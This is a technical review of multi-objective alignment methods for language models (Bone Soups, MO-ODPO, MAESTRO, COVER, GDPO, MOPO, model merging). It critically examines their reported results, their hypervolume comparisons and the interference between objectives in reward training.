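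The two-objective figures for retraining are misleadingly low because its fronts contained only two or three points, compared with nine to eleven for Bone Soups. A sparse front has a lower hypervolume even if every policy on it is excellent. For example, eleven evenly spaced mixtures of the imaginary policies A and C, scoring (0, 10), (1, 9) and so on to (10, 0), dominate an area of 45 measured from (0, 0). Keeping only (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0) reduces the area to 25, even though the scores of those three policies haven't changed.

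The gain over plain averaging is better supported, but it seems to have several causes. Training on a single reward was less stable than training on a mix. In the question-answering runs, the policy trained for factuality alone moved away from the reference policy faster and sooner reached the limit at which training stops. An expert trained partly on the other rewards ended up more factual. Mixing the rewards may help by producing better experts, as well as by placing them where averaging works better.

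Training on mixtures isn't enough on its own, however. When the researchers used the user's weights directly as merging coefficients, the mixed-reward experts did worse than plain averaging on factuality and completeness, and only slightly better on the other two pairs of objectives. The exact mixture seems to matter less. The researchers tried eight arbitrary matrices in place of their symmetrical one and ranked twelve methods on each pair. Plain averaging came last every time. Bone Soups had an average rank of 3.67, but one of the arbitrary matrices averaged 4.00.

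The gain could also come from extrapolation, which a developer could apply to plain averages too. Lee and colleagues later reran Bone Soups without extrapolation, because the released code tuned it on validation data that overlapped with the training data. Bone Soups still beat plain averaging on all three pairs of objectives they tabulated. They were mainly interested in a third method, so this is fairly good evidence that mixed-reward experts help.

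The rerun also showed that the front on the assistant task collapsed with β = 0.6, the value that *Bone Soups* had selected for question answering. The merging formula may explain why. For a user who cares about only one objective, β = 0.7 gives coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, while β = 0.6 gives 3 and −2. With β = 0.6, the merged policy is therefore the favoured expert plus twice the difference between the experts. That difference may be largely due to chance, since the experts were trained on 60/40 and 40/60 mixtures.

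### Steerable policies trained with DPO

A steerable policy replaces the merging formula with training on many weightings. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, built one called MO-ODPO. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a set of weights at random and round them to one decimal place.
2. Write the weights at the start of the prompt.
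3. Have the current policy write two replies.
4. Score both replies with every reward model, and multiply the scores by the weights to get a total for each reply.
5. Treat the reply with the higher total as the preferred one and apply DPO.

Only the sign of the difference between the two replies' weighted totals has an effect, not its size. A reply that is better on every objective has the higher total under any positive weights, so the pair improves the policy without teaching it to respond to the weights. The policy can learn to respond to them only from pairs in which each reply is better on at least one objective.

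The policies were two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. One task used rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other used rewards for the quality and factual consistency of summaries. Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO with averaged experts trained by reinforcement learning, averaged experts trained by online DPO, a steerable policy trained by reinforcement learning, and Rewards-in-Context. They gave all the methods roughly equal compute, for instance by training MO-ODPO for two passes through the data and each of two experts for one.

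The paper's abstract states that MO-ODPO Pareto-dominates existing baselines, but its results section makes an exception for the averaged experts trained by online DPO. Those experts scored highest on each separate objective and spanned a very wide front, although Gupta and colleagues judge their trade-offs inferior to MO-ODPO's because each expert did poorly on the other objective. Averaging therefore looked much worse when the experts were trained by reinforcement learning than when they were trained by the same algorithm as the steerable policy. Some of MO-ODPO's advantage over ordinary rewarded soups must come from online DPO rather than from steering. The comparison also omits policies retrained for each weighting, so it cannot show how much performance a single steerable policy loses relative to them.

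A large language model acting as judge preferred MO-ODPO's replies to those of each baseline on both tasks. This helps rule out the possibility that the gains appear only when measured by the training rewards, though a model's preference is only a proxy for human preference.

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the wide front with LLaMA-2-7B. They tried three learning rates, three ways of sampling the weights and two penalty strengths, but the policy gave much the same trade-off whatever weights it received. More passes through the data raised the scores slightly but did not spread them out. They attribute this failure to their setup rather than the method, since Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer. If the starting model rarely writes replies that differ on both objectives, DPO has few informative pairs to learn from.

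### Training on the weights served worst

Training a steerable policy requires a rule for choosing the objective weights. Researchers commonly draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per objective. With two objectives, parameters of (1, 1) make every weighting equally likely, (5, 5) favour balanced weights, and (0.5, 0.5) favour extreme ones.

The best setting depends on the task and the objectives. Gupta and colleagues got their best results with parameters of 1.0 for the assistant and 0.7 for summaries. Lee and colleagues found that (5, 5) was the best of these three settings for one pair of objectives and the worst for another. A developer would have to train several policies to find the best setting, which loses much of the saving from training only one.

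An average over weightings can also hide poor performance on a few of them. Suppose 10% of the weightings are hard. A policy change that gains one point on each of the other 90% and loses one point on each of the hard ones raises the average by 0.8 points, so ordinary training would favour it.

MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, adjusts the distribution during training. It starts from (1, 1) and repeats these steps:

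1. Draw weights for eight prompts and have the policy reply to each.
2. Replace each reward with a smoothed version of its rank among the eight, so that an objective with large numbers does not dominate.
3. Multiply the ranks by the weights to get a total Rⱼ for each reply.
4. Update the parameter αᵢ for each objective i.
5. Draw weights from the new distribution for 64 prompts, and train the policy on the ordinary weighted rewards with PPO.

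The update in step 4 is

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ)

where η is 0.1 for two objectives and gᵢ is the average over the batch of (Rⱼ − R̄)(log wᵢⱼ − E[log wᵢ]). Here R̄ is the average total, wᵢⱼ is the weight on objective i for reply j, and the expectation is under the current distribution. If replies score well whenever harmlessness has a large weight, gᵢ is positive for harmlessness and its parameter falls. With gᵢ = 0.5, the fall is about 5%. Later prompts will then tend to put less weight on harmlessness and more on whatever the policy handles badly.

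The rule selects the weighting with the lowest total, which is not always the one where the policy falls furthest short of what is attainable. In the example with A and C, an ideal steerable policy gives A when all the weight is on helpfulness, C when all the weight is on harmlessness, and an even mixture under equal weights. Its weighted total is 10 at both extremes and 5 under equal weights, so the rule would move training towards equal weights even though nothing there can be improved. Lee and colleagues prove that a policy close to the best at every weighting also comes close to solving their worst-case problem, but they note that a policy that solves the worst-case problem may still be dominated at some weightings.

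On both pairs of objectives, MAESTRO, which uses a moving distribution, matched or beat the policies trained with the fixed distributions (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5). The gain was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and larger for humour and helpfulness.

### Where MAESTRO wins and where it doesn't

The main experiments used LLaMA-2-7B with five random seeds per method and measured average hypervolume, where larger is better. Panacea is also a single model, but it takes the user's weights on the objectives through its adapter matrices instead of the prompt.

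| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Quality and faithfulness of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

On the assistant objectives, MAESTRO's lead was several times the variation between seeds. Its lowest weighted reward across the weightings was also higher than any other method's lowest. For harmlessness and helpfulness, this was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups. In a three-objective test with thirteen weightings, MAESTRO had the widest front of the methods plotted, which also included the two kinds of averaging and Rewards-in-Context.

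On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups effectively tied on hypervolume. MAESTRO led by 0.008, but its hypervolume had a standard deviation of 0.111 across seeds. It came third on average weighted reward, with 0.604, behind Panacea (0.670) and Bone Soups (0.645). At the worst-served weighting, which the method is designed to improve, it came fourth of five with −0.282, behind Bone Soups (−0.184), Rewards-in-Context (−0.244) and plain averaging (−0.274).

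Lee and colleagues explain that these two summary rewards barely conflict, so there is little Pareto front to trace. On the starting model's replies, the two rewards ranked a pair of replies in the same order 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figure was 26%. When the team replaced the summary-quality reward model with another, MAESTRO gave almost identical replies under every weighting, and even retraining produced only a slight spread.

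However, unrelated rewards can still produce a trade-off. Suppose two rewards are independent and normally distributed over the reference policy's replies, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The exact solution for penalised training then gives average rewards of w/β and (1 − w)/β for weights w and 1 − w. The front is a straight line between (1/β, 0) and (0, 1/β), which is long if the penalty is weak. So something else about the rewards or the training probably also shortened the front.

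MAESTRO's clearest advantage is that it takes little compute to train. It needed 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as Bone Soups or Panacea and slightly fewer than the average retraining run, which produces a policy for only one weighting. Lee and colleagues write that MAESTRO's front matches or exceeds that of retraining. They support this with plots, but their tables of hypervolume and worst-case scores leave retraining out, so readers cannot check the size of any gap.

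### Problems with comparing fronts

The most basic problem is that the reward models used for training usually also do the scoring, so a policy that exploits a flaw in a reward model scores higher even if its replies are no better. *Bone Soups* reports that its helpfulness and harmlessness reward models picked the reply people had preferred in only 73% and 74% of test comparisons, respectively. Its humour reward was a classifier trained to tell jokes from other text. Lee and colleagues took their helpfulness and harmlessness models from the same earlier work as *Bone Soups*, but they also rescored the replies with reward models kept out of training, a useful check that many comparisons lack.

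A front of rewards also doesn't show how far each policy has moved from the reference policy, so a method can appear to beat retraining just by moving further. Bone Soups deliberately moves further through extrapolation. MAESTRO's front improved when Lee and colleagues halved the penalty coefficient on one dataset and cut it to a third on another, while also relaxing the limit on divergence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards do not fully justify a method. They could not directly measure the divergence for output mixing, and offered sample replies as evidence that it stayed near the reference policy.

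Hypervolume scores cannot be compared between papers. For example, plain averaging of helpfulness and harmlessness experts scores 1.06 in *Bone Soups* and 8.79 in the work on MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues place the reference point just below the worst score any compared method gets on each objective, so adding one very bad method would raise the hypervolume of all the others.

Hypervolume also does not depend on which weights produced which policy. Shuffling the labels so that a request for harmlessness returned the most helpful policy would leave hypervolume unchanged but lower the average weighted reward. The average is therefore a better test of whether users get what they ask for, though it depends on the units of the rewards. The gap between the best- and worst-served weightings is less reliable, since a policy that does not respond to the weights can have a small gap.

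Because the true Pareto front is unknown, a comparison can show only that one method did better than another in a particular setup. The people who designed each setup had also invented one of the methods being compared. They had to choose hyperparameters for the rival methods, rewrite some of them from scratch, and decide whether a poor result was due to the method or to their own implementation. Lee and colleagues took some care over this, tuning Panacea and MO-ODPO on validation data and comparing MAESTRO with Bone Soups at three learning rates, with MAESTRO ahead at each.

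Results for methods that neither group invented are more trustworthy. *Bone Soups* and Lee and colleagues both tested plain averaging and Rewards-in-Context on LLaMA-2-7B, and both found averaging better for the assistant objectives and Rewards-in-Context better for summaries. They disagree about the Bone Soups method itself. In *Bone Soups*, Rewards-in-Context beats it on summaries by 1.23 to 1.12, but in the later rerun by Lee and colleagues, Bone Soups wins by 1.47 to 1.32, even without extrapolation. Bias is an unlikely explanation, because the inventors reported the less flattering result for their own method. Differences in implementation or in the reference point can evidently reverse a ranking.

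The range of models is also narrow. The language-model results come mostly from models of about 7 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues still used LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, in 2026. They limited replies to 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. In longer replies, the small errors that output mixing makes at each token can accumulate further, and a steerable policy has to keep following an instruction it read many tokens earlier.

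## Experiments on objectives that worsen under a weighted sum

During training, the weighted sum can rise for hundreds of steps while one of its objectives falls, which a Pareto front of finished policies does not show. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, by Yining Lu and Meng Jiang, measures how often this happens to language models. They define an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than both the usual noise between steps and 15% of the range it covered in training, while another objective improves after that peak.

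### Nine algorithms on one task

The main experiment trains models on maths problems from the MATH-500 dataset with three rewards, each 0 or 1. Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is right. Clarity is 1 if the reply presents an answer in the required format and marks its steps, for example with a numbered list or the words "first" and "then". Conciseness is 1 if the reply is shorter than the average reply sampled so far in training.

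Lu and Jiang compared nine existing algorithms. Five combine the rewards: a weighted sum with equal weights, a smoothed Tchebycheff scalarisation, a Lagrangian method that sets minimum values for some objectives, a method that changes the weights during training, and PAMA. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) combine the objectives' gradients, which are the directions in which each objective would move the parameters.

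On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, accuracy peaked early and then fell under eight of the nine algorithms, while clarity and conciseness improved. Under the ninth, PAMA, the model never learned the task. With the instruction-tuned version, accuracy under every algorithm except PAMA rose from 0.48 to between 0.53 and 0.58, then fell to between 0.38 and 0.46, below where it started. But on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same training improved all three objectives under seven of the nine algorithms. Only the plain weighted sum showed interference, and the model again failed to learn under PAMA.

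Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone:

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
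| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak when it was the only objective and 0.141 when all three objectives were trained together, so most of the larger fall came from combining them. The test set has only 100 problems, a fifth of MATH-500, but the gap between 0.535 and 0.359 is much larger than the variation among the three runs of each kind.

The table also suggests that conciseness caused most of the interference. Training on accuracy alone still produced fairly clear replies, whereas training on conciseness alone produced replies of two tokens. As replies get shorter, the average length falls, so the policy has to write even shorter replies to keep earning the conciseness reward. This may explain some of the interference, and a reward for staying under a fixed length might have caused less.

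### Larger models and other tasks

Lu and Jiang ran either the plain weighted sum or the changing weights on five larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but did not repeat the full comparison. Accuracy fell from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. It ended below its starting value on Llama3.1-8B (0.50 to 0.38) and Ministral-8B (0.74 to 0.51), and dipped slightly on DeepSeek-7B. The exception was Qwen3-8B-Base, where accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on one maths dataset and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another.

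A plain weighted sum also gave poor results on two other tasks. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a news-summary task, the policy's summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while the faithfulness reward, which measures how much of the policy's summary also appears in the reference, rose.

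A standard test for conflict, which checks whether the gradients of two objectives point in opposing directions, did not predict any of this. Lu and Jiang measured the gradients on three models and found that they mostly did not oppose each other and became nearly unrelated as training went on.

### The covariance law

To explain interference, Lu and Jiang work out what one small training step does to each objective. Let s(y) be the combined score of reply y and p(y) its current probability. An ideal step raises the expected score while paying a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. By the exact solution for penalised training, the new probabilities are

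p⁺(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(η s(y))

where η is the step size, equal to 1/β in the earlier notation. When η is small, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then gives

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

where s̄ is the average score under the current policy. Replies that score above average become more likely, in proportion to how far above average they are. Multiplying both sides by the reward r_m(y) for objective m and adding up over all replies gives the change in that objective:

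change in E[r_m] ≈ η · (E[r_m s] − E[r_m] E[s]) = η · Cov(r_m, s)

An objective therefore improves if the replies that score well on it tend to have high combined scores, and worsens if they tend to have low ones. The combined score changes by η times its own variance, which is never negative.

Suppose a policy gives one of two answers to a question, each half the time. The first is correct but long and disorganised, so it scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on conciseness and clarity. The second is wrong but short and tidy, so it scores 0, 1 and 1. With equal weights, the combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

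0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1/3 − 2/3) = −0.083

With η = 0.1, the law predicts that one step lowers accuracy by 0.0083 and raises the combined score by 0.0028. The exact update agrees to four decimal places, moving accuracy from 0.5 to 0.4917 and the combined score from 0.5 to 0.5028. After a hundred steps, accuracy is 0.03 and the combined score is 0.66.

### What each added objective contributes

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per objective:

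Cov(r_m, s) = w_m Var(r_m) + Σ w_j Cov(r_m, r_j), summed over all j other than m

The first term is never negative, so an objective's own reward never lowers it. Each of the other terms can raise or lower it, depending on whether the two rewards tend to rise together. In the two-answer example, accuracy contributes +0.083 to its own covariance, and conciseness and clarity contribute −0.083 each. If conciseness were the only other objective and the weights were equal, the terms would cancel and accuracy would not change. Adding clarity makes accuracy fall.

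Lu and Jiang trained on at most three objectives, so any conclusion about larger numbers is an inference from the formula. Suppose all rewards have a variance of 1, and one of them has a correlation of −0.1 with each of the others. With K equally weighted objectives, its covariance with the combined score is (1 − 0.1(K − 1))/K. This is 0.45 for two objectives, 0.12 for five, zero for eleven and negative for twelve. Each conflict is weak, but with twelve or more objectives their sum outweighs the objective's own contribution of 1/K. In this example, a developer could prevent the decline by keeping that objective's weight above 1/11, however many others there are. Only a few objectives can be protected this way, because the weights must add up to 1.

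If the rewards are uncorrelated, the covariance is 1/K, so the formula predicts that each objective improves, but five times more slowly with ten objectives than with two.

### Where the law fits the results

The law fits one of the declines well. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the helpfulness reward had a much smaller average covariance with the combined score than the instruction-following reward. The helpfulness reward's covariance was negative on 42% of training prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 lower than it began, while instruction-following gained 0.19. However, the helpfulness reward was only a word count, capped at 150.

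The larger declines do not fit the law. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36, although accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of training prompts. The program pass rate fell even though its covariance was almost never negative, and coverage collapsed on XSum with a negative covariance on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang explain that the law describes a single update, not where training ends up. That can't be the whole answer, because steps that each raise an objective cannot lower it in total. Something the law leaves out must be responsible. The law treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so learning to be brief on one problem can shorten the reply to another. Real steps may also be too large for the approximation, and the law concerns training prompts, while the declines were measured on test prompts.

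### Raising the weight of a lagging objective

COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting) is the controller that Lu and Jiang built from the law. After each update, it calculates the covariance between each reward and how strongly the update favoured each reply. It keeps a running average c of this covariance for every objective and compares it with a target c* that the developer has chosen. The weight then changes by

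w ← w · exp(a · max(0, c* − c))

where a sets the speed of adjustment. If the covariance is at or above the target, the weight stays the same. If it is below, the weight goes up, and it never comes down again, although its share of the total can fall when other weights rise.

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER reduced the fall in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, compared with the plain weighted sum, but lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. These figures are for a covariance target of 0.40, the highest that Lu and Jiang tried. The covariance was usually between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached the target, so the controller raised the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33% of the total to 74%. Targets of 0.15 or less, which the controller could sometimes meet, did not help. The successful version was therefore closer to a fixed schedule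 than to a controller that adjusts to the covariance, and a developer might do as well by putting more weight on accuracy.

Lu and Jiang tested fixed weights on IFEval. With the weights held at COVER's averages, instruction-following scored 0.676, compared with 0.714 for COVER. They take this as a sign that timing matters. But the fixed weights scored higher on helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729), so the comparison is weak evidence for the controller.

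COVER cut the fall in the program pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090 but lowered conciseness by a similar amount. It did not protect coverage on XSum, which lost nearly half its value within ten steps, before the weight could rise. At 7 billion parameters, the best target was 0.10, and a target of 0.40 gave lower accuracy at step 210 than the plain weighted sum. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective while worsening another and does not improve on the weighted sum for every objective.

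### Why the model might matter

The covariance law does not explain why Qwen3 models improved on objectives that Qwen2.5 models lost. Lu and Jiang look for the answer in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that

½ ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ (V* − V)

Here V is the expected combined score, V* is its maximum and ∇V is its gradient. If μ is positive, the gradient can be small only when the score is near its maximum, so training cannot stall at a poor policy that satisfies only the easy objectives. They derive the formula

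μ = (1/2B) · [p*/(1 − p*) · s* · γ − 2Bσ]

where p* is the probability the policy gives to the best reply, s* is that reply's score and B is a limit on the size of any score. The terms γ and σ describe how changes in the parameters affect the network's next-token scores. On this account, a model that already gives good replies a reasonable probability is easier to train on several objectives at once.

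The theorem does not support this idea, though the idea is plausible. The proof assumes that each token of the best reply has probability at most 1 − ε, which keeps p*/(1 − p*) below 1/(Lε) for a reply of L tokens. The other assumptions limit s* to B and γ to about √L · ε · σ. The positive part of the bracket is then at most about Bσ/√L, which is smaller than the 2Bσ subtracted from it, so μ is never positive. This calculation is not in the paper. Lu and Jiang did not measure μ for any model, because its terms take too much computation, and they present the theorem mainly as a framework for explanation.

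A simpler hypothesis is that the Qwen3 models may have had more padding to remove from their replies before they lost necessary steps. Qwen3-8B-Base began with replies of about 1,900 tokens and ended with about 650, while the other large models ended with about 100. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the one algorithm that showed interference had cut replies to about 210 tokens.

### Normalising each reward before adding

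Several other methods address the same problem, but no experiment compares them all. Lu and Jiang tested MGDA and changing weights alongside COVER, but not GDPO or MOPO.

GDPO modifies GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples a group of replies to each prompt and compares them. GRPO adds up each reply's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how far training raises or lowers the reply's probability. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this discards information. For example, a group might contain two replies scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one reply earns neither reward, its advantage is −0.71 and the other's is 0.71, whether the other earns one reward or both.

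GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the results, which gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. It then normalises again over the whole batch, so the advantages do not grow as developers add rewards. Normalising each reward separately also removes the dependence on units, since doubling a reward does not change its normalised value. However, the rewards can still conflict. In the earlier two-answer example, all three rewards have the same spread, so the wrong answer still wins by two rewards to one after normalisation.

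The results are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard competition test, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO but did not prevent the loss:

| Model | AIME accuracy before training | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
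| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

In return, GDPO cut the share of AIME replies over the limit from between 71% and 92% to at most 6.5%. On tool use, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO, averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The only other method compared, GRPO without division by the standard deviation, never learned the format. On writing code with three rewards, GDPO's advantage was mainly fewer bugs and fewer overlong replies, and pass rates were about the same.

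Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights was a poor way to set priorities. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected how many replies exceeded the limit, because the length reward was so easy to earn. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its value before training, although the share of replies that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The covariance law suggests that this helps because short wrong answers no longer earn the length reward, so it stops favouring them over correct ones.

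### Changing the weights during training

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that some objectives stop improving early but keep their full weight. One of their two methods uses the objectives' gradients to estimate which would contribute most to overall improvement, and gives those more weight. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, it reached a better front than fixed weights did. In the later comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, final accuracy was 0.361 with changing weights and 0.359 with the plain weighted sum. Yining Lu led both projects, so there is little reason to suspect bias against the method. The Qwen3-8B result came from a model family whose objectives tend to improve together anyway.

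The other method keeps the user's weights and multiplies every reward by a bonus after each step. The bonus is larger if the latest checkpoint increased the hypervolume of the front found so far:

bonus = 0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(increase in hypervolume)

All the rewards get the same bonus, so their relative importance and the signs of their covariances do not change. Under standard GRPO the bonus should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. But Lu and colleagues report that with GRPO and extra weight on accuracy, the method raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and cut replies from 701 tokens to 619. Unless their version of GRPO leaves out that division, differences of this size are due to chance. The gains they report with REINFORCE, where the bonus does matter, are no larger. With the same weights, accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805 and length fell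 from 837 tokens to 827.

### A step that helps every objective

MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, dates from 2009. It moves the parameters along the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. If that average is not zero, a small enough step along it improves all the objectives. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients are (1, 0) and (−3, 1). Their equally weighted average is (−1, 0.5), and a step in that direction makes the first objective worse. The shortest average is about (0.06, 0.24), with weights of 0.76 and 0.24, and it improves both objectives at the same slow rate.

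Despite this guarantee, MGDA had the largest fall in accuracy of any method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base in Lu and Jiang's comparison, 0.42 from its peak, although that figure is from a single run. On IFEval it reached a perfect helpfulness score but only 0.541 on instruction-following, compared with 0.693 for the plain weighted sum. One possible reason is that an objective near its maximum has a gradient close to zero. The shortest average of the gradients then consists almost entirely of that one, so the update does little for the objectives that still need to improve. The guarantee also assumes exact gradients, while training estimates them from a sample of replies.

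### Floors on the secondary objectives

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes MOPO, a method that maximises one primary objective and sets a floor under each of the others. The objective and the floors are defined in terms of human comparisons, so MOPO needs no reward model. A floor of 0.6 on harmlessness, for example, would require the policy's replies to win at least 60% of harmlessness comparisons against the replies in the dataset. MOPO also penalises KL divergence from the reference policy.

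The algorithm weights each secondary objective by a multiplier, which rises while the objective is below its floor and falls while it is above. COVER also raises the weight of a lagging objective, but bases the change on the objective's covariance instead of its level.

A policy can appear to meet a floor on a finite dataset and then miss it in use. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore require the policy to meet the floor on a pessimistic estimate. They get this estimate by reweighting the data to make the secondary objective look as bad as possible, within a limit on how far the reweighted data may depart from the original.

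The first tests of MOPO used artificial problems with two objectives and a known Pareto front. Policies trained with DPO missed large parts of the front, whether the comparisons came from one objective, from a weighted sum, or only from cases where both objectives agreed. Policies trained with MOPO came close to the front. Language models trained with MOPO on human comparisons also reportedly dominated those trained with competing methods. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri's dissertation of December 2025, includes tests on assistant replies and Reddit summaries, one of them with three objectives.

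In Lu and Jiang's comparison, the method most similar to COVER is the Lagrangian one, which also uses multipliers but has no pessimistic estimate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base it finished with higher accuracy than COVER (0.44 against 0.42, in single runs), but its replies were several times as long. On IFEval it had the highest instruction-following score of any method (0.755), but its conciseness ended at 0.582, below the floor of 0.85.

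## Experiments that raise the number of objectives or merged models

Most experiments on merged and steerable policies balance two or three rewards, too few to show whether a method performs worse as objectives are added. A few merge four or more policies trained on different rewards. Many more merge policies trained on different subjects, such as chemistry and code. Merging by subject is usually easier, because the answer to a chemistry question seldom has to score well on code too.

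### Averages of four and five reward experts

In 2023, Rame and colleagues trained four LLaMA-7B experts as assistants, each on a different reward model, and averaged their parameters with equal weights. They took the result to confirm that averaging scales to more rewards. However, as in their two-reward assistant test, the reward models all measure whether an answer is adequate, so averaging has little conflict to resolve.

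Their image-captioning test is more informative because it varies the number of experts. Each of the five experts trained on a different standard measure of how closely a caption matches human-written captions: BLEU1, BLEU4, ROUGE, METEOR or CIDEr. The researchers tested averages of one to five experts and plotted the scores on radar charts, where each measure has its own spoke. The average of all five enclosed the largest area.

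The area of a radar chart is a poor summary because it depends on the order of the spokes. A policy that scores 1 on two of the five measures and 0 on the rest encloses some area only if the two spokes are adjacent. The charts also show only three of the ten possible pairs of experts.

The five measures can conflict, since a shorter caption may score higher on BLEU and lower on ROUGE, but they all reward overlap with the same human captions. Equal averaging also tests only one point on a five-objective front. Good results on these measures are therefore weak evidence that averaging would work for five strongly conflicting rewards.

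### Merging two to ten task experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, argue that adding more experts to a merge stops helping after about four to six. They fine-tuned low-rank adapters for Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on ten subject areas from a collection of instructions. They merged two, four, six, eight or ten of these experts with two search algorithms. GENOME repeatedly merges pairs of models, adds random changes and keeps the models that score best on validation questions. Model Swarms moves a group of models through parameter space towards the best ones found so far.

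The tests covered six benchmarks, including competition maths (MATH) and commonsense questions (CSQA). The table gives averages over five random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. The averages across all six benchmarks are calculated from the published scores.

| Experts | GENOME, MATH | GENOME, CSQA | GENOME, all six | Model Swarms, MATH | Model Swarms, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
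| 2 | 11.82 (0.5) | 64.52 (1.7) | 40.6 | 10.10 (0.4) | 40.3 |
| 4 | 15.82 (0.9) | 70.42 (0.7) | 42.7 | 16.22 (1.4) | 42.8 |
| 6 | 15.78 (0.7) | 71.14 (1.0) | 42.8 | 15.60 (0.3) | 42.5 |
| 8 | 15.54 (0.3) | 70.10 (0.6) | 42.5 | 15.30 (0.7) | 42.3 |
| 10 | 15.44 (0.8) | 69.88 (0.7) | 42.4 | 15.04 (0.9) | 42.6 |

The gain from two experts to four is clear on MATH and CSQA. Beyond four, most differences are too small to distinguish from chance. GENOME's MATH score falls by 0.38 between four and ten experts, less than half the standard deviation at either size. MATH performance may still be declining slowly, since the average drops at every step beyond four under both algorithms. But on EmoryNLP, a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, Model Swarms improves at every step, from 34.54 with two experts to 35.86 with ten.

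The averages are over random seeds, not over every possible choice of experts, so the jump at four may depend on which experts were merged. A good search algorithm could leave out an unhelpful expert, so even a real decline might be a failure of the search rather than of merging.

A second experiment merged experts in physics, chemistry and biology, then added finance and finally medicine, but tested only the first three fields. This is a problem because there is little reason to expect a finance expert to improve the titles of physics papers. When the number of experts grew from three to five, the score for physics titles fell from 56.70 to 55.22 on Gemma-2-2B but rose from 56.26 to 57.08 on Llama-3.1-8B.

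### The argument for an upper limit

Wang, Xu and colleagues support the claim with a theorem. They treat each expert's changes to the starting model's parameters as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and assume the same correlation ρ between any two experts. The equal average of n experts then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

which falls towards σ²ρ as n grows. Their proof requires the variance to stay at least Δ above this floor, which gives the limit

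n ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ

The text of the paper describes Δ differently, as the minimum reduction in variance that each expert must bring. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1, the formula allows eight experts. The condition in the text allows only three, because the fourth expert lowers the variance from 0.467 to 0.4, a reduction of 0.067.

Under either definition, the developer chooses the threshold Δ. Making it a tenth as large raises the formula's limit to 80 experts. The limit is a rule for stopping when further changes are small, and the derivation does not imply that merging more experts makes the model worse.

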